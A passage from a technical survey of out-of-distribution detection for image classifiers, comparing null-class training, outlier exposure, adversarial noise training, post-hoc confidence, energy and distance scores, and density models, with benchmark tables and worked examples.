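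For each method, Dhamija and colleagues set the threshold so that a given share of null inputs passed, then measured the share of familiar inputs that the network accepted and labelled correctly. The table shows that share when 1 percent of null inputs pass. For null examples, the digit network trained with letters, and a separate CIFAR-10 network trained with half of CIFAR-100's broad categories.

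| Known classes | Null inputs in the test | No null examples | Null class | Uniform targets | Objectosphere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Devanagari characters | 7.8% | 75.3% | 95.8% | 96.6% |
| Digits | Printed letters (notMNIST) | 49.5% | 90.7% | 95.2% | 95.6% |
| Digits | CIFAR-10 photographs | 92.9% | 97.3% | 98.0% | 97.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Other half of CIFAR-100 | 23.4% | 34.3% | 35.0% | 36.0% |
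| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 46.0% | 48.0% | 42.8% | 50.7% |

The gain on Devanagari is large, but the digit network reduced every image to only two features so they could be plotted, which probably made the ordinary network unusually poor at separating scripts. The ordinary network also does much better under a looser threshold that accepts 10 percent of the Devanagari characters, classifying 90.1 percent of digits correctly.

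The photograph network had 1,024 features and gained less. Multiplying its softmax confidence by the feature length raised the objectosphere results to 43.3 percent for the other half of CIFAR-100 and 54.5 percent for house numbers. The two halves of CIFAR-100 contain different classes but come from the same collection of small photographs, so the training nulls resembled the test nulls in style. For house numbers, which come from a different collection, a null class improved the result by only two percentage points, and uniform targets made it worse than using no null examples.

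### Null images made from digits

A designer can also make null examples by altering the training images. *Utilizing a Null Class to Restrict Decision Spaces* (Roos, 2020) begins with a toy problem of three-pixel images in which brightness ramps either up or down. An ordinary network divided the whole cube of possible images between the two classes. When half the training examples were uniform noise labeled null, the accepted regions shrank tightly around the real ramps.

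Noise works well in three dimensions because it can fill the cube. About 15,000 noise images, roughly the number in this experiment, are enough for a grid with about 25 points along each side. A 28-by-28 digit has 784 pixels, most of them almost pure black or white, so digits lie near the corners of a 784-dimensional cube. That cube has about 10²³⁶ corners, and Roos's MNIST networks were each trained on about 600,000 null examples, which can cover only a tiny fraction of them.

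Roos therefore tried two further kinds of null image. Mixed images are the average of two different digits and fill the gap between the classes. Shuffled images are digits cut into square tiles and rearranged, which keeps the pen strokes but loses the overall shape. Roos trained 30 networks with each combination of null images and 30 without any. The networks trained without null images read 99.23 percent of the test digits correctly, and the others read about 99 percent correctly.

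The rejection test used digits altered to cause errors. The alteration raises or lowers every pixel's value by the same amount ε, in the direction that most increases the network's loss.

| Null images in training | Range of ε with few wrong digit labels |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise only | little better than the ordinary network |
| Including mixed digits | up to about 0.6 |
| Including shuffled digits | from about 0.5 upwards |
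| Including both | the whole range tested, 0 to 1 |

Mixed digits help with small changes because a small change moves an image away from its corner of the cube along the faces, where the mixed digits lie. Large changes produce unrecognisable patterns of extreme pixel values, which are closer to shuffled digits. In each case, the network rejected inputs that resembled its null examples. Uniform noise resembled neither kind.

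The best networks avoided errors mostly by rejecting images. They rejected nearly all images with ε above 0.1, including many that a person can easily read. Roos computed the alterations using the ordinary networks and then tested the null-trained networks on the altered images, so the test does not measure resistance to alterations aimed at the null-trained networks.

### Training on noise, and on the worst noise nearby

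Hein and colleagues wanted a method that required no knowledge of the null inputs a system would meet. They filled half of each training batch with the blurred noise described earlier. Their loss for a noise image z is the logarithm of the network's confidence:

L(z) = max over k of log p_k(z)

Like the uniform-target loss, it has its minimum when all classes are equally probable. They call this method confidence enhancing data augmentation, or CEDA.

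CEDA lowers confidence at the noise images themselves, but the network may remain confident at points between them. The second method, adversarial confidence enhancing training (ACET), therefore searches around each noise image for the point with the highest confidence and trains on that point:

L_ACET(z) = max over u of L(u), where no pixel of u differs from z by more than 0.3

An exact search would be too slow, so the algorithm takes 40 small steps that follow the gradient towards higher confidence. Each step needs another pass through the network, so training takes much more computation than CEDA. The test used a stronger search of 200 steps around new noise images. The table shows the networks' mean confidence on the resulting adversarial noise.

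| Training set | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.000 | 0.102 | 0.162 |
| House numbers | 1.000 | 0.946 | 0.101 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.112 |
| CIFAR-100 | 1.000 | 0.985 | 0.013 |

All the CEDA networks gave uniform outputs on ordinary noise, with a confidence of 0.100 for ten classes and 0.010 for a hundred. For networks trained on colour images, however, a short search around the same kind of noise found inputs that produced almost full confidence. CEDA had therefore made these networks uncertain on typical noise but not throughout the surrounding region. ACET made them uncertain there too, with almost no loss of accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the error rate was 8.87 percent for both the ordinary and CEDA networks and 8.44 percent for ACET.

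This uncertainty extends to some real images but not others. The next table gives AUROCs for networks trained with only noise as null examples.

| Training set | Null inputs | Ordinary | CEDA | ACET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Clothing | 0.972 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| MNIST | Handwritten letters | 0.883 | 0.895 | 0.912 |
| House numbers | Classrooms | 0.945 | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.938 | 0.960 | 0.973 |
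| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.850 | 0.978 | 0.981 |
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.856 | 0.850 | 0.852 |
| CIFAR-10 | Classrooms | 0.872 | 0.864 | 0.858 |
| CIFAR-100 | House numbers | 0.710 | 0.874 | 0.912 |
| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.718 | 0.711 | 0.720 |

For the CIFAR-10 network, training on noise reduced FPR95 on house numbers from 78.3 percent to 14.6 percent with CEDA and 11.8 percent with ACET. The noise contained no digits, so this is strong evidence that null examples can generalise. One possible reason is that blurred noise and house numbers both consist largely of smooth patches of colour. But neither method improved detection of CIFAR-100 images or classrooms. Hein and colleagues observe that confidence is harder to reduce when the null images resemble the training images in structure.

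### High confidence farther out

ACET networks have ReLU units, so the theorem about scaled inputs applies to them too. Hein and colleagues ran the same scaling test on them. The table gives the median factor at which confidence reached 99.9 percent, and the share of images on which confidence was still above 95 percent after clipping.

| Training set | Median factor, ordinary | Median factor, ACET | Overconfident after clipping, ordinary | Overconfident after clipping, ACET |
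|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.5 | 3.0 × 10¹⁵ | 98.7% | 0.0% |
| House numbers | 28.1 | 49.8 | 99.9% | 50.2% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8.1 | 45.3 | 99.9% | 3.4% |
| CIFAR-100 | 9.9 | 9.9 | 99.8% | 0.0% |

High confidence returned on every dataset, though usually farther from the valid range. On CIFAR-100, ACET did not change that distance, but it eliminated the errors on clipped images. The results on clipped images matter more for a system that only receives valid images.

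The house-number network was still overconfident on half of the clipped images. Scaling uniform noise by 49.8 and clipping it sets about 98 percent of the values to the maximum, so these images were almost white. The training noise contained nothing like them, because Hein and colleagues had stretched every noise image to the full range of brightness. This gap in the training noise can't fully explain the errors, since the CIFAR-10 network trained on noise stretched the same way and made few of them.

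By the theorem, a ReLU network's confidence far from the data approaches 1 for whichever output grows fastest, and that output can be a null class. For inputs x on a line, for example, a network with logits 4x and −4x for the two known classes and 8|x| for the null class rejects every distant input with near certainty. Uniform targets cannot achieve this, because the theorem prevents the known classes from staying equally probable far from the data. However, neither the theorem nor null examples near the data guarantee that training will find a network that rejects distant inputs.

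### Whether a sample of null inputs is enough

Null inputs are too varied to sample in full. There are more than 10¹⁸⁸⁸ possible 28-by-28 images with 256 levels of grey, and almost none of them are digits. Defenders of negative training reply that the sample need not be complete if a network trained to reject some null inputs also rejects many others.

The results of Dhamija and colleagues suggest when this is true. Including handwritten letters in the training set helped a digit reader reject CIFAR photographs, but training with the photographs did not help it reject letters. A network can separate digits from photographs by texture or the amount of grey, and neither feature helps with letters. To reject letters, it has to learn the shapes of the digits more precisely, which also lets it reject photographs. Difficult null examples are therefore more useful than easy ones, which is probably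 also why random patterns helped so little with rejecting letters in Vasconcelos's experiment.

Difficult examples protect a network only against inputs they help it distinguish. Roos's mixed digits worked for small alterations but not for large ones, even though large alterations made the images look less like digits. Gupta, Adami and Dolson also found that an extra class for fooling images gave little protection when they searched for new fooling images. The reply is therefore strongest for inputs that differ plainly from the known classes, such as photographs sent to a digit reader, and weakest for closely related classes. A designer who knew that a sea lion classifier would be sent pictures of fur seals could collect examples, but might then simply add a fur seal class.

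### Generated outliers

Recent methods try to produce difficult null examples automatically. *Enhancing OOD Detection Using Latent Diffusion* (2024) says that collecting representative null examples is one of the main challenges for outlier exposure. It describes an earlier method, VOS, which samples points from low-density regions of a network's feature space and trains the network to treat them as outliers. These points are lists of features that don't correspond to any actual image.

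Newer methods generate null examples with diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture in many small steps. *BOOD* (Liao and colleagues, 2025) takes the features of training images that lie closest to the boundary between two classes and pushes them across it. A diffusion model then turns the resulting features into images. With CIFAR-100 as the familiar set, *BOOD* lowered average FPR95 to 10.67 percent, from 40.31 percent for the previous best method, and raised AUROC from 0.902 to 0.974.

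Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *GOOD* that altering a diffusion model's text-based input, as many earlier methods do, produces outliers with too little variety. They instead steer the generation process with one signal based on the image and another based on the classifier's features. The resulting images serve as null examples in ordinary outlier exposure. At test time, *GOOD* also combines a distance in feature space with an estimate of the image's likelihood, so its performance does not depend only on the generated examples.

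Such results strengthen the case for difficult null examples, but they don't show that a classifier can learn to reject without outside data. Text-to-image models are trained on huge collections of captioned pictures, which may include the classes in the test set. A designer who uses such a model to generate null examples is still indirectly sampling from its training collection.

The generator also has to place its images at the right distance from the known classes. *Diffusion-Based Semantic Outlier Generation via Nuisance Awareness for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) reports that existing diffusion models often produce outliers too far from the training images to teach subtle distinctions. Its method therefore builds outliers directly from training images. *Bad-OOD* (2026) finds that generated outliers degrade detection if they are too far from the training data or too close to it,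 and proposes a way to identify the harmful ones.

On the line, outliers too close to the familiar data cause false rejections. Suppose a generator produces as many null examples as there are familiar ones and puts them all between 1.3 and 1.7, just to the right of the right-hand class's centre. The ideal null output is then above 0.88 throughout that interval, so the classifier rejects everything in it, including about 19 percent of the right-hand class. Because none of the null examples are near x = 3, the classifier also learns nothing about inputs there.

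## The case for scoring an ordinary trained network

Local units and null examples both change a network's training, which is often impractical. As Müller and Hein point out, the best networks usually start with pretraining on large datasets, some of them not public, so most users cannot repeat it. Post-hoc detection leaves the weights unchanged, on the premise that a network trained only to classify already responds differently to unfamiliar inputs. The designer computes a familiarity score from the network's features or logits and rejects any input that scores below a threshold.

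With most of these scores, the network gives accepted inputs the same labels as before, so it loses no accuracy on them. But at the usual threshold, the system rejects one in twenty familiar inputs.

### Softmax confidence and ODIN

The simplest score is the maximum softmax probability,

s(x) = max_i p_i(x)

which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline. It should work if familiar inputs contain more of the features that the network learned to rely on, and so give one class a larger lead. The idea carried over to text. A classifier trained to judge film reviews separated them from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. But a network that labelled parts of speech in newspaper articles managed only 0.80 for tweets and 0.61 for blog posts, which are closer in style to newspapers.

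Softmax confidence also separates right answers from wrong ones on familiar images, with an AUROC of 0.93 on CIFAR-10, so a low value may reflect ambiguity rather than a lack of similar training data.

ODIN, the method of *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, makes two changes. It divides the logits z_i by a large temperature T, and it moves every pixel by a small amount ε in the direction that raises the confidence in the predicted class ŷ:

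p_i(x; T) = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

x̃ = x + ε · sign(∇ log p_ŷ(x; T))

The score is the largest p_i(x̃; T). At T = 1, it depends mostly on the gap between the top class and its closest rivals. When T is very large, it depends on the average gap between the top class and all the others. A large T helps because a familiar class often resembles another. A photograph of a dog may also produce a high logit for "cat" but very low ones for "car" and "truck", while an unfamiliar image may produce similar logits for every class except the top one. The table shows this with invented logits for four classes.

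| Input | Logits | Confidence, T = 1 | Average lead | Confidence, T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | 10, 8, 0, 0 | 0.881 | 7.3 | 0.2514 |
| Null image | 10, 6.5, 6.5, 6.5 | 0.917 | 3.5 | 0.2507 |

The null image gets higher confidence than the other image at T = 1 but lower confidence at T = 1,000. The difference at T = 1,000 is tiny, but a threshold can still separate the two because the null image scores lower.

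Moving the pixels raises the logarithm of the confidence by roughly ε times the sum of the absolute gradients. Familiar images tend to have larger gradients than null images with the same confidence, so their confidence rises more.

With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, ODIN reduced FPR95 on cropped Tiny ImageNet pictures from 34.7 to 4.3 percent. It did little for related classes; when a DenseNet was trained on 80 of CIFAR-100's classes and the other 20 served as null inputs, FPR95 fell only from 84.1 to 81.1 percent. The researchers chose T and ε separately for each null set, using 1,000 of its images. They report that the choice of tuning set seemed to matter little, but the method still needed some null examples.

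### Energy

Softmax discards the overall level of the logits. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a score that keeps it. They define the energy of an input as

E(x) = −log Σ_i exp(z_i)

and treat low energy as a sign of familiarity, so the score is −E(x), the log-sum-exp of the logits. (The general formula includes a temperature, here set to 1.) The score is linked to softmax confidence by

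log max_i p_i = max_i z_i + E(x)

Softmax confidence therefore compares the log-sum-exp with the largest logit, and anything that raises both equally cancels.

| Logits | Softmax output | Log-sum-exp |
|---|---|---|
| 10, 0, 0 | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 10.0001 |
| 1, −9, −9 | 0.9999, 0.00005, 0.00005 | 1.0001 |

Liu and colleagues found the same effect in a network trained on CIFAR-10. A familiar photograph and a house number had softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99, but their energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11. At such high confidence, the energy score nearly equals the largest logit.

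Why should familiar inputs have larger logits? The loss for an example of class y is the log-sum-exp minus z_y. A small training step on the logits raises z_y and lowers the others in proportion to their probabilities. This changes the log-sum-exp in proportion to

p_y − Σ_i p_i²

which is positive if y is already the most probable class, unless some classes tie. With probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, for example, it is 0.7 − 0.54 = 0.16. Training therefore tends to raise the energy score of examples that the network already classifies correctly. Liu and colleagues go further and describe energy as theoretically aligned with the density of the inputs.

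That claim is too strong for a network trained only to classify, because adding the same number to every logit of an input leaves the loss unchanged. In the earlier example of two classes on a line, a network with logits 4x and −4x computes the exact posterior. So does one with logits −2(x − 1)² and −2(x + 1)², because the logits differ by 8x in both networks. The two networks therefore have the same loss on every example, but their energy scores at x = 10 are 40 and −162. At x = 1, the centre of one class, the scores are about 4 and 0. Judged by these scores, x = 10 is far more familiar than the centre of the class to the first network and far less familiar to the second.

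Along a ray away from the data, each logit of a ReLU network eventually becomes a straight line in the distance travelled. If any of these lines slopes upwards, the energy score grows without limit, and the input looks more and more familiar. The score falls only if every logit falls. Softmax confidence usually approaches 1 in both cases, so using the energy score removes one cause of overconfidence but doesn't restore rejection by lack of data.

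Liu and colleagues used six sets of null images to test a WideResNet trained on CIFAR-10. Scoring by energy lowered average FPR95 from 51.0 to 33.0 percent, but average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919, and it fell on textures and house numbers. The benefit was therefore mostly near the 95 percent threshold.

They also used energy as a training target, which loses the advantage of leaving the network unchanged. The extra loss penalises familiar examples with energy above one margin and null examples with energy below another. Training this way with a large collection of null images reduced FPR95 to 3.3 percent, compared with 8.5 percent for outlier exposure. The margins must be chosen carefully. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (2026), which tests detectors on plant diseases, sets them from the original network's energies on familiar and null validation images.

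### OpenMax

Even when an input's largest logit is high, its other logits may form an unusual pattern. A photograph of a hammerhead shark normally raises the logits for other sharks and large fish, but not for baseballs. OpenMax, which Bendale and Boult introduced in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (2016), checks for such patterns. It averages the logits of each class's correctly classified training examples, then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard curve for extreme values, to the largest distances between those examples and the average (the 20 largest in the ImageNet experiments). The fitted curve gives W_c(d), the estimated probability that an input at distance d from the average for class c is an outlier for that class.

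For a new input, OpenMax ranks the classes by logit and adjusts the top α of them. The class ranked i loses a share of its logit,

r_i = ((α − i)/α) · W_i(d_i)

and the amounts removed add up to the logit of a null class:

new z_i = z_i · (1 − r_i)

z_null = Σ_i z_i · r_i

Softmax then runs over all K + 1 logits. The system rejects the input if the null class wins or if the winner's probability is below a threshold. (The algorithm as printed has 1 − W_i in place of W_i. That would leave the logits of distant inputs unchanged, contrary to Bendale and Boult's own explanation.)

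Suppose the top logit is 10 and the others are zero. If OpenMax transfers 40 percent of the top logit to the null class, the top class still wins, 6 to 4. If it transfers 60 percent, the null class wins. Now suppose the top logit is 1,000. The input would look extremely familiar by its energy score, but its logits are far from the class average, so W is close to 1. With α = 10, the null class receives about 900 and the input is rejected.

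Bendale and Boult tested a pretrained AlexNet on 50,000 ImageNet photographs, 15,000 photographs from 360 other classes and 15,000 fooling images. OpenMax handled 3,450 more images correctly than softmax with its best threshold, a gain of 4.3 percentage points. It was especially good at rejecting the fooling images, whose makers had raised one class's score without reproducing the usual pattern across the other 999.

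The method is worse at rejecting unknown classes that resemble known ones. Bendale and Boult note that an unknown species of shark may produce nearly the same pattern as a known one, so they kept the threshold on the winning class's probability. OpenMax also departs from the pure post-hoc approach. It can reorder the known classes, which can change an accepted input's label, and Bendale and Boult suggest using a sample of null images to choose its settings.

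### Distance to class means

The Mahalanobis score, which Müller and Hein credit to Lee and colleagues (2018), moves the distance test from the logits to the features φ(x). In current use, these come from the last layer before the logits. From N training examples, the designer computes the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix, shared by all classes, that records how features vary around their class means:

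Σ = (1/N) · Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (φ(x_i) − μ_c)(φ(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

The squared distance to class c and the familiarity score are

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c)

s(x) = −min_c d_c(x)

The inverse matrix Σ⁻¹ measures distance in standard deviations. If the features have a standard deviation of 2 in one direction and 0.5 in another, moving 2 units in the first direction adds 1 to the squared distance, while moving 2 units in the second adds 16.

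The Mahalanobis score assumes that each class forms a Gaussian cloud and that all the clouds have the same shape. As with LeNet-5's distance units, the term quadratic in the features is the same for every class, so softmax would cancel it, but the Mahalanobis score keeps it.

A variant for near-OOD inputs, due to Ren and colleagues (2021), also fits a single Gaussian to all the training features and subtracts its squared distance d_0:

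s_rel(x) = −min_c [d_c(x) − d_0(x)]

The table shows these scores for the two classes on a line, with x as the only feature. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1.25.

| Input x | Softmax confidence | Energy score, logits 4x and −4x | Smallest squared distance | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 4 | 4 |
| 1 | 0.9997 | 4 | 0 | −0.8 |
| 10 | 1 | 40 | 324 | 244 |

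Both distances identify x = 10 as unfamiliar, while softmax confidence and energy rate it as the most familiar of the three.

Subtracting d_0 removes variation that has nothing to do with the classes. Suppose each input also has a brightness value u, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both classes. Brightness adds u² to both d_c and d_0, so it cancels. This helps if brightness only adds noise to the comparison between a familiar class and a close relative. But an input with x = 1 and u = 20, unlike anything in the training set, has the same relative distance as a typical example, −0.8, even though its ordinary squared distance is 400.

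### Distance to the k-th nearest feature

Nearest-neighbour scores drop the Gaussian assumption. The version in common use, from Sun and colleagues (2022), rescales every feature vector to length 1 and measures the distance to the k-th closest training example:

s(x) = −‖φ(x)/‖φ(x)‖ − v_(k)‖

Here v_(k) is the k-th closest of the rescaled training vectors. Dubuisson and Masson's distance rule was similar, but it averaged the distances to all k neighbours and used measured features instead of learned ones.

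Avoiding those assumptions takes more memory. For a network with 1,024 features and ImageNet's 1.3 million training images, the detector stores about 1.3 billion numbers. The Mahalanobis score needs about 2 million, for the 1,000 class means and one matrix.

Atypical training examples cause another problem, because a null input may lie near one. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Bank Enhancement for Distance-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, clip each stored feature value that is unusually far from its mean. Suppose the mean is 0, the limit is 2 and a stored example has a value of 5. A null input at 4 is 1 away from it, while a familiar input at 0.5 is 4.5 away. Clipping changes the stored value to 2, so the null input is now 2 away and the familiar input is 1.5 away. On photographs of plants outside ImageNet's classes, clipping lowered the nearest-neighbour method's FPR95 by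 5.65 percentage points.

### Local classifiers added after training

These distance scores are local classifiers applied to the features of a nonlocal network. The expression exp(−d_c/2) is the response of an ellipsoidal RBF unit centred on the mean of class c. Rejecting an input when its smallest Mahalanobis distance is too large is therefore the same as Kramer's rule of rejecting an input when no unit responds strongly enough. As with RBF units, the designer needs no null examples to define the accepted region.

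But the network did not learn its features together with these units. In a deep-RBF network, the loss pulls each example towards its class centre, whereas ordinary training only has to put the classes on the correct sides of flat boundaries. The features may form clouds of any shape, and nothing in training stops the network from mapping null inputs into them. It therefore takes separate experiments to find out whether distance between learned features is a good guide to unfamiliarity.

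The distance scores also differ in how they treat inputs far from the data. Along a ray, a ReLU network's feature vector eventually takes the form tu + b, where t is the distance travelled and u and b are fixed vectors. The Mahalanobis distance then grows with t², unless u is zero, and so eventually exceeds any threshold. The nearest-neighbour score uses the feature vector rescaled to length 1, which approaches the direction of u, so the score levels off, possibly at a value that the detector accepts. Rescaling therefore removes one of the guarantees that make RBF networks attractive.

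### Why rescaling helps on photographs

Rescaling usually improves the Mahalanobis score on photographs. Müller and Hein noticed that the original score performed very differently on networks of similar quality. One transformer, SwinV2-B, classified 87.1 percent of ImageNet photographs correctly but had an FPR95 of 58.2 percent on NINCO. Another transformer was less accurate, at 84.5 percent, but had a much better FPR95 of 31.3 percent.

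They traced the difference to the length of the feature vectors. If the features of a class were Gaussian, their lengths would be nearly equal, because many small random variations average out over 1,024 dimensions. In SwinV2-B, the lengths varied widely, both within classes and between them, so one covariance matrix could not fit every class. For example, if one class has a variance of 1 in some direction and another class of the same size has a variance of 9, the shared variance is 5. An input 3 units from the tighter class's mean in that direction is three standard deviations away and should get a squared distance of 9, but it gets only 1.8. This kind of error made the distances too small for null images with short feature vectors, so they looked familiar.

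Mahalanobis++ divides each feature vector by its length before computing the means, the covariance matrix and the distances. On SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2 to 31.3 percent. It also eliminated the failures on simple synthetic images, where the original score had failed on 10 of the 17 sets. ViT-B/16, the vision transformer with the better original score, already had nearly Gaussian features. Rescaling made its results slightly worse, raising its average FPR95 over five null sets, including NINCO, from 25.7 to 28.3 percent.

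The prototype method of Peng and colleagues also uses feature vectors of length 1, but it requires retraining the network.

### Results in 2025 and 2026

The largest comparison in Müller and Hein's study covers 44 ImageNet networks. The table gives FPR95 in percent, averaged over five sets of null photographs, for all 44 and for three of them. Two of the three are ResNet-50s with the same design, but one learned by contrastive training, which pulls the features of same-class images together. The third, EVA02-L, is a large vision transformer and had the best result of all.

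| Score | All 44 networks | ResNet-50 | ResNet-50, contrastive | EVA02-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 52.7 | 72.0 | 54.0 | 27.0 |
| Largest logit | 49.0 | 75.8 | 48.4 | 24.3 |
| Energy | 53.0 | 95.9 | 47.3 | 22.6 |
| ASH | 90.7 | 80.3 | 40.6 | 91.0 |
| k-th nearest neighbour | 48.9 | 67.8 | 47.0 | 25.8 |
| ViM | 41.9 | 53.1 | 72.0 | 18.0 |
| Mahalanobis | 42.5 | 49.5 | 95.5 | 19.7 |
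| Relative Mahalanobis | 41.8 | 62.5 | 90.2 | 21.1 |
| Relative Mahalanobis++ | 38.9 | 70.4 | 63.7 | 20.4 |
| Mahalanobis++ | 34.9 | 52.0 | 44.5 | 17.7 |

ViM combines features with logits, while ASH prunes and rescales the network's internal responses before computing a score. Mahalanobis++ had the best average and ranked first on 30 of the 44 networks. On NINCO alone, its lowest FPR95 was 18.4 percent, with a large ConvNeXt V2 network.

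The choice of network matters at least as much as the choice of score. Plain softmax confidence on EVA02-L beats every method on either ResNet-50. Energy on the first ResNet-50 and the original Mahalanobis score on the contrastive one do no better than a score that ignores its input, which would accept 95 percent of null images. ASH is the best method in the table on the contrastive ResNet-50 but is close to useless on average.

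One possible reason the energy score failed is the number of classes. If 1,000 logits are all zero, their log-sum-exp is log(1,000), or 6.9. If one logit is 6 and the other 999 are −5, the log-sum-exp is 6.0. A completely undecided network can therefore get a higher energy score than a confident one. The largest logit does not have this problem, and it did better than energy on the same ResNet-50.

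In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) studied the effect of training more systematically by testing 21 post-hoc detectors on 56 ResNet-50s, all trained on ImageNet but with different methods. Detection improved as the networks became more accurate, then declined when advanced training methods raised accuracy further. No detector was best for every network. A designer who replaces a classifier with a more accurate one therefore has to test the detector again, even if the architecture is the same.

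The early results for ODIN and energy also depend on the network. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025) tested both methods and softmax confidence on ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10, with four sets of null images. Softmax confidence had an average FPR95 of 31.5 percent, better than energy at 42.2 percent and ODIN at 58.5 percent. This reverses the order in the papers that introduced ODIN and energy.

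Stoica and colleagues' own score is based on the idea that null inputs lie closer to the boundaries between classes. For each class other than the predicted one, a search finds a nearby feature vector, called a counterfactual, that the network would assign to that class. The score is the average distance from the input to the counterfactuals, divided by the distance from the input to the mean of all training features. On CIFAR-100, the better of two search methods gave an average FPR95 of 13.8 percent, against 50.5 percent for ViM, the best of the older scores. On CIFAR-10, that method gave 29.5 percent and the other gave 25.8 percent, both worse than the best older score's 23.8 percent.

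However, distance to a boundary does not measure lack of data. On the line, the boundary and the overall mean are both at 0, so the ratio is 1 for every input except 0. Without the division, x = 10 would score as more familiar than either class centre. The method's success on CIFAR-100 therefore depends on where the trained network places null images, and the formula gives no guarantee far from the data.

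Scores for vision-language models can use words in place of null images. With CLIP, a designer can compare each image with the class names and also with a long list of negative labels, words that describe none of the classes. The familiarity score is the share of the softmax probability that goes to the class names:

s(x) = Σ_{class names} exp(sim/τ) / Σ_{all labels} exp(sim/τ)

Here sim is the similarity between the image and a label, and τ is a small temperature. Suppose τ is 0.01, the only classes are "dog" and "cat", and a picture of a teapot has a similarity of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.20 to "cat". Softmax over these two names gives "dog" more than 99.99 percent. If the list of negative labels includes "teapot", with a similarity of 0.32, the combined share of the two class names drops to 12 percent.

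The negative labels act as a null class made of words, and the designer has to choose them as carefully as null examples. If the list included "puppy", a photograph of a young dog with similarities of 0.30 to "dog" and 0.31 to "puppy" would score only 27 percent, and the system might reject it even though it shows a dog.

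## The case for modelling how likely the input is

Density models estimate directly how common an input is, whereas energy and feature distance are only indirect signs of it. Supporters of density models take "lack of data" to mean a low value of p(x), the probability density of familiar inputs at x, and reject x when p(x) is below a threshold. In the example of two classes on a line, the density is 0.399 at either class centre, 0.108 at the ambiguous midpoint and about 2 × 10⁻⁷¹ at x = 10, so any threshold between the last two values rejects only x = 10.

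Users of industrial neural networks had trouble showing that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use. In *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation*, Bishop (1994) argued for modelling how likely the input is to address this problem. Bishop used a system that monitors oil flow in pipelines to study how an input's novelty relates to the reliability of the network's output.

### Density as a decision rule

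The argument treats null inputs as one more class with its own density q(x), as negative training with a null class does. If a share α of all inputs are null, an input x is more likely to be null than not exactly when α·q(x) is greater than (1 − α)·p(x). Nobody knows q, but if it has a constant value c over the region of interest, the condition becomes a density threshold: p(x) < αc/(1 − α). Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, credit this result to Bishop and add that, under the same assumption, no other score has a higher AUROC.

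In the earlier example, a network trained on evenly spread null examples learns the same rule and rejects inputs beyond about 1.83 on either side. A density model reaches that rule from familiar data alone, but it still relies on an assumption about null inputs.

The simplest estimate of p(x), a kernel density estimate, puts a Gaussian bump of width h on each of the N training examples and averages them:

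p(x) = (1/N) · Σ_l (2πh²)^(−d/2) · exp(−‖x − x_l‖² / 2h²)

Here d is the number of dimensions. This is an RBF network with a unit on every training example, equal output weights and γ = 1/(2h²). *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection* (Roberts and Tarassenko, 1994) used fewer units, adding Gaussians to a mixture as needed during training. Their network detected epileptic seizures in medical recordings as departures from the normal state.

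Kernel estimates work poorly when the data has many dimensions, because even a large training set leaves most of the space empty. Järve and colleagues tried one on the features of a standard convolutional network, and its AUROC on near-OOD images was 0.60 for CIFAR-10 and 0.51 for a 200-class version of ImageNet. Deep generative models, which learn to produce new examples like their training data, seemed to offer much better estimates.

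### House numbers more likely than photographs

One such model, Glow, is an invertible network f that turns an image into a vector of Gaussian noise. Its density is

log p(x) = log p_z(f(x)) + log |det J(x)|

where p_z is the density of the noise, J is the matrix of derivatives of f, and |det J| measures how much f stretches the volume around x. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018), in *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, trained Glow on one image set and measured the likelihood of another. They report bits per dimension, the negative base-2 logarithm of the density divided by the number of pixel values, so lower numbers mean more likely images.

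| Training set | Test images | Bits per dimension |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 3.464 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 2.389 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | 2.958 |
| Fashion-MNIST | MNIST digits | 1.833 |

The gap of 1.075 bits per value adds up to about 3,300 bits over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image. The model typically gives an image of a house number a density 2³³⁰⁰ times that of a photograph like those it was trained on, so a density threshold would reject the photographs first. Images of a single colour were more likely still, at 0.589 bits per value. Two other kinds of generative model showed the same pattern, and averaging five copies of Glow made almost no difference. A model trained on house numbers did not give CIFAR-10 images higher densities than house numbers.

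### Variance, complexity and misfit

Nalisnick and colleagues proposed that images of house numbers "sit inside of" CIFAR-10, meaning that their pixel values have roughly the same average but vary less. As this explanation predicts, moving any image's pixels towards mid-grey raised its likelihood.

Lu, Hao and Chen (2026), in *Deep Networks Favor Simple Data*, found evidence against it. They added noise to the house numbers, which raised their pixel variance only from 0.05023 to 0.05027, still well below CIFAR-10's 0.06262, but pushed their likelihood below that of CIFAR-10.

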